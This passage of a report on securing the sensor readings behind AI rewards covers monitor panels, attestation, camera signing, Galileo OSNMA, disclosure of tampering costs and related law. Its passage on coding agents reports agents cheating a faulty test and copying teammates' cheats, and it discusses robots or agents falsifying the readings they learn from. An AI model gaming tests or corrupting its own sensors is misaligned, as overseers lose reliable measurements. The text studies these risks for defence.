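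Other panels had similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51, and in one test by Afrin and Shihab, four were equivalent to about 1.5.

Using models from different developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training didn't eliminate shared errors. Panels can still help. The one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, and Afrin and Shihab found that five judges chose slightly better answers than single judges.

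These numbers come from judging text and may be different for monitors that examine camera images. They also measure errors on ordinary examples, so, like accident records, they don't reflect what happens when someone searches for a case that fools every monitor. Ten monitors may then protect no better than one.

Monitors could also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such influence among AI agents that write code. Vaid gave the agents programming problems that each had one wrong test and told them not to cheat to pass it. When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents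 with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, a reviewer based on the same model as the agents approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is encouraging, since it suggests that a model can recognise a cheat that other copies of itself are willing to use. But agents could also learn a working method from the record of rejected cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, almost always labelled as rejected, 59 went on to cheat.

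The effect depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On the second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

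Vaid tested the agents doing the work rather than monitors, so it remains unclear whether monitors would approve a false reading because other monitors had. An easy precaution is to have each monitor record its judgment before it can see the others'. Operators could also keep details of rejected tricks out of records that working agents can read, though Vaid leaves to future research whether this stops the tricks from spreading.

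Separate judgments are of limited use if every monitor relies on the same camera, because one staged scene may fool all of them. If a robot drops a product into the wrong basket, a scale under the correct one would probably do more to reveal this than several extra models examining the same video.

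## Signed readings and attested devices

A scale under the correct basket helps only if its reading reaches the reward program unaltered. Attestation is cryptographic evidence, which an operator can check remotely, that a reading came from a particular device running particular software.

### How a device attests to a reading

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A device holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one, and changing a single digit of the message makes the check fail. For a sensor reading, the process has four steps:

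1. Protected hardware in the device creates the private key and never releases it. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifiers trust, issues a certificate that links the public key to the device.
2. When the device starts, the hardware measures the software by computing a hash *h*, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes.
3. When the sensor produces a reading *y*, the hardware signs it together with *h*, the time *t* and a counter *n* that rises by one with each reading.
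4. A verifier checks the signature and the certificate, compares *h* with a list of approved software, and confirms that *t* is recent and *n* is higher than the last value it accepted.

Without the time and the counter, someone could record a genuine signed reading of 22°C and send it again on a cooler day. If the last accepted counter was 4,812, the verifier rejects any reading numbered 4,812 or lower. If the next reading is numbered 4,820, the verifier can also detect that seven readings are missing, but signing can't ensure that they are delivered. An operator who accepts unsigned readings whenever signed ones are missing gains little from signing, because an attacker can block the signed readings and send false unsigned ones.

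Phone cameras already use most of this process. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google's Pixel 10 signs photos. Before certifying a key, Google's certificate authority checks that the phone is genuine, that it started an approved version of Android, that the camera app is the registered one, and that the phone's security chip created the key. The phone keeps a trusted clock separate from the one its user can change, so it can timestamp photos offline as long as it stays switched on.

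### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows which key signed the reading, which software the device had loaded, and that nobody has changed the reading since. The key identifies the device only if nobody has copied the key. A hash identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws, and a hash taken at startup can miss later tampering with the running program.

The signature also doesn't show whether the reading was right. The Pixel follows a standard for recording the history of images and other files, set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA (2025) explains that its credentials can be used to check whether that recorded history is well-formed, unaltered and signed by a trusted party, but not whether it is "true". C2PA's security guidance gives the example of a photo of a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs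 what came through its lens, but a viewer may think the photo shows a real event. Similarly, if someone did warm the air around the Paris thermometer, a thermometer that signed its readings would have signed the falsely high reading too.

The guidance also considers false data that enters between a camera's lens and the processor that signs the image. Signing protects data only from the moment it is signed, so a cable that carries readings from a sensor to a separate signing processor remains exposed. Putting the signing hardware inside the sensor would remove that weakness.

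Caldarelli and Ornaghi (2025), in *Two thousand years of the oracle problem*, similarly distinguish an oracle's data source from the channel that carries the data. Secure processors can attest to the channel, but the source still has to be trustworthy. They compare modern oracles with the one at Delphi, where a city sent a trusted emissary to write down the priestess's answer and bring it home. A seal on the letter might have exposed a dishonest emissary, but it would not have helped in the case that Herodotus and Thucydides describe, in which Athenians corrupted the priestess herself to influence Sparta.

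Secure processors, signed photos and authenticated navigation signals protect different parts of the measurement chain:

| Form of protection | Thing measured | Sensor | Data in transit | Program that uses the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processor in a sensing device | No | Only the software that handles its readings | Yes, after signing | Only if it also runs in a secure processor |
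| Camera that signs images | No, apart from checks for flat screens | Only the software that handles its images | Yes, after signing | No |
| Galileo's authenticated navigation message | Partly | No | No | No |

### Secure processors

A secure processor runs a program in isolation from the rest of the computer, including the operating system, and can attest to which program it is running. Little public evidence shows how well this works in factory sensors or robots, so a research prototype is a better guide. In *DEXO*, Li, Alom and colleagues (2025) designed a market where people sell data from the sensors in their phones and other connected devices. A program in the protected part of each device's processor prepares the raw data and attaches proof of which program and device produced it.

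The program then splits the data into shares and sends each to a different server. With five servers, any three shares are enough to reconstruct the data, so two corrupt servers can neither read it nor keep it from a buyer who has paid. The design stops someone from inventing readings on an ordinary computer, at almost no cost, and selling them as the output of a thousand devices. It doesn't stop an owner from manipulating what a real device measures, for example by holding a temperature sensor over a radiator.

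The program that calculates a reward or payment can also run in a secure processor, usually on a server. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use cheap hardware to defeat the protection these processors provide. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of one, Battering RAM, at under $50 and of another, WireTap, at about $1,000. Both work on servers with an older type of memory.

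The third, TEE.fail, works on servers with the newer type. According to The Hacker News (2025), its equipment costs less than $1,000 and can extract secret keys from protected parts of Intel and AMD processors. Earlier research had priced similar equipment at around $170,000, so an operator relying on that figure would have overestimated the hardware cost at least 170-fold. SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia's system for protecting computations on its AI chips also depends on the affected technology.

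Besides the equipment, TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and control of the core of its operating system, though the attack itself takes only three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of these protections. A stranger may have to spend far more than $1,000 to get into a guarded data centre. The server's owner already has the physical access and control that the attack requires, so attestation from a server is weak evidence if its owner profits from a false result.

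These prices apply to servers and are weak evidence of what it would cost to attack the small security chips in phones and sensors. The Pixel's chip has passed the most demanding level of attack testing under Common Criteria, which uses the point scores described earlier. That is evidence that extracting a key from it is hard, but it doesn't show how much the extraction would cost.

### Cameras that sign their images

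Camera makers now sell image signing as a feature. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations a system that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks an image's history, initially for two camera models. The signing licence for Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* costs photographers $24.99 a year. The system also checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, which is meant to expose a photo of a screen.

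Sony's check is unusual because it tests what is in front of the camera. It probably would not have exposed the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, since both the hand and the object were three-dimensional. Sony warns that its reports do not verify that a photo shows what someone claims it shows.

In 2025, Nikon had to withdraw its signing certificates. It released software on 27 August that let its Z6 III camera sign photos, and confirmed a flaw eight days later. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack had got a valid signature for an image that came from a camera without a certificate. He later got his own Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture. PetaPixel doesn't say how much this cost, but Horshack used consumer cameras that he already had.

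The flaw led a genuine camera to sign a false image, so Horshack didn't need to extract the key, and even perfect key protection would not have prevented this. An estimate of the cost of corrupting a signing device therefore has to include the cost of finding a software flaw, which may be much lower than the cost of breaking into the device's security chip.

Nikon suspended the service, but cameras that already had a certificate could go on signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service, so it also invalidated every certificate it had issued. The available checking tools still accepted the false images because they did not check for invalidated certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, the images failed. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites went on accepting them.

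Honest photographers were affected too, because Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing images were no longer valid as proof. The signing service was still disabled almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). During a similar outage, an operator who relied on signed readings to pay contractors or run a plant would need another source of evidence.

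### Authenticated navigation signals

Each navigation satellite sends receivers a message giving its orbit and clock settings. A receiver also needs the signal's arrival time to calculate its distance from the satellite. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has authenticated these messages since July 2025 through a free service called OSNMA.

OSNMA uses a chain of keys. Galileo's operators create the chain in advance with a function *H* that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so that

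*K*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ).

They sign only the root key, *K*₀. The satellites then use the keys in the opposite order, starting with *K*₁. They broadcast each message with a tag computed from the message and the current key, and release that key only afterwards. The receiver repeatedly applies *H* to the released key until it gets *K*₀, which proves that the key belongs to the chain. It then recomputes the tag and compares it with the one it received. Someone who has heard *K*₁ can't work out *K*₂, because that would require reversing *H*.

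Once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute valid tags, so the receiver must reject tags that arrive after the key's release, which requires a reasonably accurate clock. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), receivers with normal clock accuracy can calculate a position from newly authenticated data every 30 seconds, and those with less accurate clocks every 240 seconds. Receivers must check at least 40 tag bits for each set of data, so a random guess has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing.

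Guessing a tag is unlikely to be the cheapest attack, however, because OSNMA does not authenticate a signal's arrival time. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a small timing error can produce a large position error even if every message is genuine. The European Union does not guarantee the authenticity of a position calculated with OSNMA, says the service is not for safety-critical uses, and has no plans to certify receivers. Zeng, Liu and colleagues produced false GPS positions with $223 of equipment, but OSNMA does not yet cover GPS, so it is unclear how much more a similar attack on an OSNMA receiver would cost.

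The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) describes a service that is meant to close part of this gap by authenticating the distance measurement on one of Galileo's signals. Internal testing began in December 2025, and the service was still in preparation in July 2026.

A signing camera contains a private key that its owner may want to misuse, whereas an OSNMA receiver needs only public keys, so taking one apart doesn't help anyone forge a signal. This advantage matters for trucks, whose owners may want to falsify their drivers' records. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph that supports OSNMA. But OSNMA does not protect the position after the receiver has calculated it, so the tachograph needs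 its own protection against tampering by the truck's owner.

### How much signing raises the cost

A tamperer can choose the cheapest attack, so signing a sensor's readings raises the cost of corrupting it only to that of the cheapest attack still available. Suppose that altering a thermometer's data in transit costs $200 and that signing raises this to $20,000, the cost of extracting the key. If warming the air around the thermometer costs $3,000, signing raises the cost of corrupting it from $200 to $3,000. If warming the air costs $50, even unbreakable signatures leave the cost at $50.

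Signing can still be worthwhile in the second case. An attacker in another country may be able to alter data in transit from thousands of sensors at once, while warming the air requires someone to visit each sensor. Signing would leave the cost of a single false reading unchanged but could make a large-scale attack much more expensive.

An extracted key reverses this advantage, because the tamperer can use it to sign any number of false readings without going near the sensor. If extracting the key costs $20,000 and each false reading then costs $1, forging seven or more readings is cheaper in total than warming the air at $3,000 a time.

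Sharing a key among sensors makes them less secure, because an attacker who extracts it once can forge readings from all of them. The Pixel, by contrast, uses a new key for every photo, so a stolen key works for only one image. An attacker who could make the phone request new certificates for false images would not face that limit.

Google chose single-use keys for privacy, so that nobody can link two photos by their keys. This also makes tampering harder to investigate, because someone who finds one false photo can't use its key to identify others from the same phone. Privacy matters less for a factory sensor, so a key that identifies the sensor in every reading seems preferable.

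### Revocation, enclosures and inspection

Defenders can revoke a stolen key's certificate once they discover the theft, and verifiers will then reject anything new that the thief signs. Suppose each false reading has a 1% chance of revealing the theft, and revocation takes effect immediately. The thief can then expect to send about 100 false readings before losing the key. If the key cost $20,000 to extract, that adds about $200 to the cost of each false reading, compared with $2 if the thief could send 10,000.

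Revocation may take effect late or not at all. C2PA notes that a thief can keep signing with a stolen key until someone revokes it and the news reaches the people or systems checking the signatures. Nikon's experience shows that the news may not reach them even when the manufacturer revokes the key. Galileo can broadcast a revocation or an alert to every receiver through its satellite signal. This should work better than leaving each user to look for one, provided that manufacturers have built their receivers to respond.

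Choosing the date from which to revoke a key is also difficult. C2PA allows an authority to revoke only the signatures timestamped after a chosen date, so that genuine older images remain valid. If someone stole the key in March and the authority revokes signatures only from June, three months of false images will still pass. An earlier date would catch them but might also invalidate genuine images. Revocation also can't recover an irreversible payment already made because of a false image.

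Tamper-evident enclosures, which show visible damage if someone opens them, mainly raise the risk of detection. They may deter a person who needs a false meter reading every month for years, because an inspector is likely to see the damage eventually. They offer less protection against someone who needs a false reading for only 12 minutes, unless the enclosure sends an alarm immediately. They also don't prevent warm air outside the enclosure from affecting a temperature reading.

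The evidence is better for inspection than for enclosures alone. Spot checks exposed the altered electricity meters in Puerto Rico. Signatures would not have replaced those checks, because the insiders who sold the alterations might also have had access to the signing system. Inspectors who compare a sensor with a reference instrument can catch a false reading even if its signature is valid, but only if the tampering is still happening when they arrive.

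For a robot that learns from its sensors, signing mostly blocks kinds of tampering that the robot is unlikely to discover by moving around. The robot can still cover a lens or rearrange objects during ordinary practice, and the camera will sign the resulting image. Signing is more useful against an AI agent that can write code or reach the network carrying the readings. In that case, the operator should keep the signing key and the software that reads the sensor out of the agent's control. Keeping that software separate from the robot's policy also lets the hash exclude the policy. Training changes the policy constantly, so if the hash covered it, the verifier would have to approve a new version after every update.

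## Whether and how to publish the cost

An operator who has estimated what it costs to corrupt a sensor can keep the figure private, share it with a few people or publish it. The main reason to publish is that people the operator doesn't know about may depend on the sensor. The main risk is that tamperers can also read the figure.

### What a usable figure has to state

A bare figure such as "$2,500" would be almost useless without the conditions it applies to. A usable entry might look like this, with invented details:

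| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reading and use | Air temperature in a cold store, used to pay the firm that runs it |
| False reading | At least 3°C too low for at least an hour |
| Risk of detection | At most 10% before payment |
| Assumed tamperer | Any outsider, but not staff with keys |
| Method of estimate | Two assessors priced 14 methods and tried five on site |
| Range | $600 to $2,500 |
| Date and expiry | 1 March 2027, valid for a year or until the sensor, site or use changes |
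| Assessor | Name of the firm, and who paid it |

The top of the range is the price of the cheapest method that the assessors got to work. The bottom, $600, is their guess at the price of a method they missed, so a cautious user would rely on that figure. If a robot were trained on this thermometer's readings, the entry would also have to list the methods the robot could carry out itself.

EU law already requires a similar entry for noise. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers of noisy machines must state the sound level, its uncertainty, the operating conditions and the measuring method. Sales literature that describes the machine's performance must include the same information. Manufacturers may use measurements from a comparable machine, but that would work badly for tampering because so much depends on the site.

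### What organisations publish now

Nobody seems to have published an entry like this for a sensor behind an AI system's reward. A security certificate comes closest in some ways, since it lists a product, an assessor and the level of attack potential the product resisted. But it doesn't include a price, or the size or duration of the false reading the attacker wanted.

Protection classes, such as WELMEC's risk classes, state how much protection a type of instrument needs, not what a particular instrument would cost to corrupt. A planned European machinery standard, EN 50742, does the same. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, manufacturers will assess a machine's exposure, the attacker's capabilities and the time available, and use the result to give each safety function a level from SRSL0 to SRSL3. The draft applies the method to a packaging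 machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. The draft was in its final vote in October 2026.

Bug bounty terms do include a price, but it is an offer and not a finding.

### The case for publication

Publishing the cost lets users, including those the operator has never heard of, limit how much depends on one sensor. Météo-France could have warned the airport privately, but it didn't know a prediction market was using its readings, so it couldn't have warned the market. With a published figure, the market would at least know what payout was too large. But limiting each contract separately is not enough. If ten contracts each pay $500 on the cold store's temperature, each is below the $600 estimate, but one false reading could earn $5,000. Users would also need to know the total that depends on the reading, which is harder to publish because there may be no one who knows it.

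Buyers could also use a published cost to compare products. Schechter, who proposed measuring a system's "cost to break" by offering rewards, argued that developers neglect security because buyers can't measure it and so don't pay extra for it. Counting security features doesn't solve this, because rivals copy the features and every developer still claims to be the most secure.

Published costs can sometimes be compared even when they describe different false readings. Suppose thermometer A costs $10,000 to corrupt by 1°C for a minute, and thermometer B costs $4,000 to corrupt by 5°C for an hour, with the same tamperer and risk of detection. A larger and longer error can't cost less than a smaller and shorter one on the same thermometer, so A costs more to corrupt for either false reading. If the prices were swapped, B might be harder to corrupt, or it might cost more only because its error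 was larger and longer. Manufacturers would have to agree on a few standard false readings to avoid this problem.

The benefit to insurers is more doubtful. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often tampering will succeed and how much it will lose each time, and neither can be worked out from the cost to corrupt. An insurer could still refuse cover when the amount at stake exceeds that cost. The nearest evidence concerns cyber warranties, in which the seller of a security product promises to pay if the product fails. A study that Schneier quotes under his tag "economics of security" found that these warranties don't transfer enough risk to fix the market, partly because vague obligations and excluded events leave buyers unsure what is covered.

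Finally, outsiders could correct a published estimate by demonstrating a cheaper method. This is a strong argument for publishing if people have a legal and worthwhile way to report what they find. As with bug bounties, though, those who already know a method may prefer to use it than report it.

### The case against publication

A published list of what it costs to corrupt each sensor would also show attackers which sensors are the weakest targets. Computer security experts have debated a similar problem for decades. A London School of Economics blog describes two options for someone who discovers a software flaw. Full disclosure means telling everyone as quickly as possible, so that users know to protect themselves, but attackers learn of the flaw too. Coordinated disclosure means telling the software's maker first, so that it can start on a fix before attackers learn of the flaw.

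The evidence gives some support to disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that disclosure leads software makers to release patches sooner. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly, so secrecy did not keep attackers away. They also found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, presumably because the patch drew attention to it. An operator who suddenly puts a fence around a thermometer may likewise alert attackers to a weakness.

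Publishing a working attack is riskier. A study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that criminals gain a head start when attack code becomes public before a patch, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. Security teams also take longer to deal with the flaw in these cases, even once a patch exists. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that the researchers found little evidence that releasing the code led to earlier detection or faster protection. These are correlations, and flaws that attract early attack code may be harder to fix for other reasons.

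A cost figure reveals much less than attack code, so this evidence seems to favour publishing the price and withholding the method. But physical sensors differ from software. Most readers could guess how to corrupt an outdoor thermometer for $50, and its operator may have no way to stop people from warming the air around it, whereas a software maker can usually patch a flaw.

Delaying publication can still help, because users can act faster than anyone can replace the sensor. An operator could give the users it knows about a month to reduce what depends on the sensor or add a second source of evidence, and then publish. The delay doesn't help users unknown to the operator, who stay exposed until publication.

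Publishing the cost of corrupting a sensor as a coarse band, such as $1,000 to $10,000, would give tamperers less help in choosing between targets. But users would have to plan for the bottom of the band, so a sensor that costs $9,000 to corrupt would support only $1,000 in payouts. Letting operators of weak sensors publish nothing would not protect them for long, because once most operators of strong sensors had published their figures, tamperers could treat silence as a sign of weakness.

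A published figure becomes a target, and bands also make this problem worse. If $10,000 is the boundary between two bands, an operator whose sensor costs $9,500 to corrupt has a strong reason to raise that cost by $500. The cheapest way may be to block the one method that the assessors priced, even if a slightly different method would still work. Assessors can reduce this problem by looking for new methods in each assessment instead of reusing the old list.

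Estimates also go out of date. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, a presentation on Common Criteria evaluations, Ruiz Gualda (2009) put the real world "two steps in front" of certification. He argued that evaluators have limited resources and real attackers do not. He expected laboratories to do better with products in restricted environments, where access and inside knowledge matter more, than with products anyone can obtain and study. If so, an estimate for a sensor inside a guarded plant should stay accurate longer than one for a sensor sold in shops.

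An expiry date is a good answer to this, provided that users plan around what an attack will cost on the last day before expiry. If new tools halve the cost of an attack every year, a $20,000 estimate that is valid for a year supports only $10,000 in payouts. Some changes, such as the cheap new attacks on secure processors, are too sudden for any fixed expiry period to handle. So the assessor also needs a way to withdraw a figure early, and users need to check for withdrawals, which many tools failed to do after Nikon invalidated its certificates.

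A published number can also seem more precise than it is. When five European bodies assessed the same imaginary instruments, their scores sometimes ranged across the whole scale. Publishing a range helps, but the range is much less reliable than the uncertainty of a noise measurement, which an engineer can estimate by repeating the measurement. Assessors can't sample attack methods that no one has thought of. Publishing how many methods they tried and how long they spent would probably be more informative, because readers could then judge how thorough the search was.

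The objection specific to AI is that the agent may read the figure and learn which of its sensors is easiest to corrupt. A language model that controls a robot or a budget could find the figure online or learn it in training. Højmark and colleagues found that documents about a grader changed how a model behaved, so the concern is realistic. It doesn't apply to a simple robot policy that takes in only camera images and joint positions.

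The safest response is to disclose the figure only to auditors and keep it out of the agent's training data and reach. A very capable agent might be able to work out the figure itself, and secrecy would then mainly keep it from people. But secrecy does little harm here, because the agent's operators, who most need the figure, already have it.

Whether to publish should depend mainly on who uses the reading. If strangers settle bets and insurance claims on a public weather station, they need the information and have no other way to get it. Publishing a cost range, with the conditions it assumes and an expiry date, seems worth the risk as long as the methods stay private. If only one company uses a sensor in its own locked plant, publication has few benefits, and showing the full estimate to an independent auditor is probably enough.

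### Who should estimate the cost, and who should pay

An operator who chooses and pays the assessor will tend to get a flattering figure. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, although only 19% were there. Assessors of sensors might likewise place their estimates just above the boundary of a band.

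Plants also paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements. An estimate of the cost to corrupt a sensor should raise the same suspicion if very little was paid for it, since a serious search for ways to corrupt the sensor takes time.

In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half to a new system with four parts:

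- The regulator assigned auditors at random, so plants could not choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution. Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015. Because the experiment tested all four parts together, it can't show how much each contributed, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors.

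Most of this system could work for sensors, but the repeat checks would need a change. An engineer who repeats a pollution reading can find that the auditor's number was too low or too high. A second team that looks for ways to corrupt a sensor can show that an estimate was too high, by finding a cheaper method. If it finds none, the estimate may still be too low. An assessor who lost money only when somebody found a cheaper method could avoid losses by giving every sensor a very low estimate. To prevent this, assessors should always base the top of the range on a method they have demonstrated at the stated price.

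Schechter suggested that competition could supply the money instead. A company would reward people for reporting flaws in its own product and fix each one until the reports stopped, to support a claim that breaking the product costs at least the reward. It would also buy a flaw in a rival's product, to show that breaking the rival's product costs no more than the price it paid. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase and the price without telling the rival what the flaw was.

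This gives somebody a reason to look for cheap attacks, while an operator has none. But the comparison holds only until the rival fixes the flaw. Leaving a known flaw in a gas detector or a robot's emergency stop to win a sales argument would be hard to defend, so a central pool seems better for safety sensors.

### What current laws require

California and New York regulate the developers of the largest AI models. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The law's list of required topics doesn't mention sensors or the readings used for rewards, though a developer could choose to include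 them.

A developer might still have to report a model that feeds false camera images to a monitoring system. Developers must tell the state within 15 days if a model uses deception to subvert their controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so a factory robot that cheats on its reward would almost never count.

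New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The amending bill lists nearly the same topics and also leaves out sensors. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and charges large developers a share of the cost of the office that enforces the law. This charge resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but it pays for the regulator rather than for assessors.

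Both laws allow partial secrecy. Developers may remove details from published documents to protect cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They also send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and the state will publish anonymised totals of incidents. An operator could use the same arrangement for sensors, publishing the cost of corrupting them as a range and giving the regulator the full estimate.

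The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the EU AI Act's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 15, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy but need not state how hard its inputs are to falsify. The article mentions redundancy as one way to make a system robust, and requires protection against "unauthorised third parties", including against inputs designed to cause mistakes. It never mentions sensors, and the reference to third parties seems to leave out falsification of the readings by the owner or the system itself.

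Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A robot that blocks its own camera and then learns from the result arguably creates such a loop, though the wording suggests that lawmakers had bias in mind. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. The provisions will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

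The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to requiring evidence about sensors. The text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to protect hardware that transmits signals or data, and is relevant to accessing safety-critical software, against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that hardware, legitimate or not. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. A machine must not change its own settings or rules while learning if this could create a hazard.

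These rules could cover a sensor that stops a robot when a person comes near, although the section on corruption doesn't use the word "sensor". They probably don't cover a sensor that only determines a reward, unless a false reward could make the machine dangerous. They also focus on interference with the machine, so source manipulation would leave no intervention to record.

EN 50742 is meant to help manufacturers meet these requirements. According to DIN's *Safety of Machinery*, the standard's scope includes hardware that can transmit signals or data, if that hardware could affect safety. IBF Solutions reports that the draft treats communication between sensors and actuators as something to protect, and accepts physical evidence such as a broken seal where digital records aren't practical. These provisions do not include a published cost for corrupting a sensor.

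A 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act, so they could include a duty to test whether someone, or the machine itself, can falsify the readings the machine learns from.
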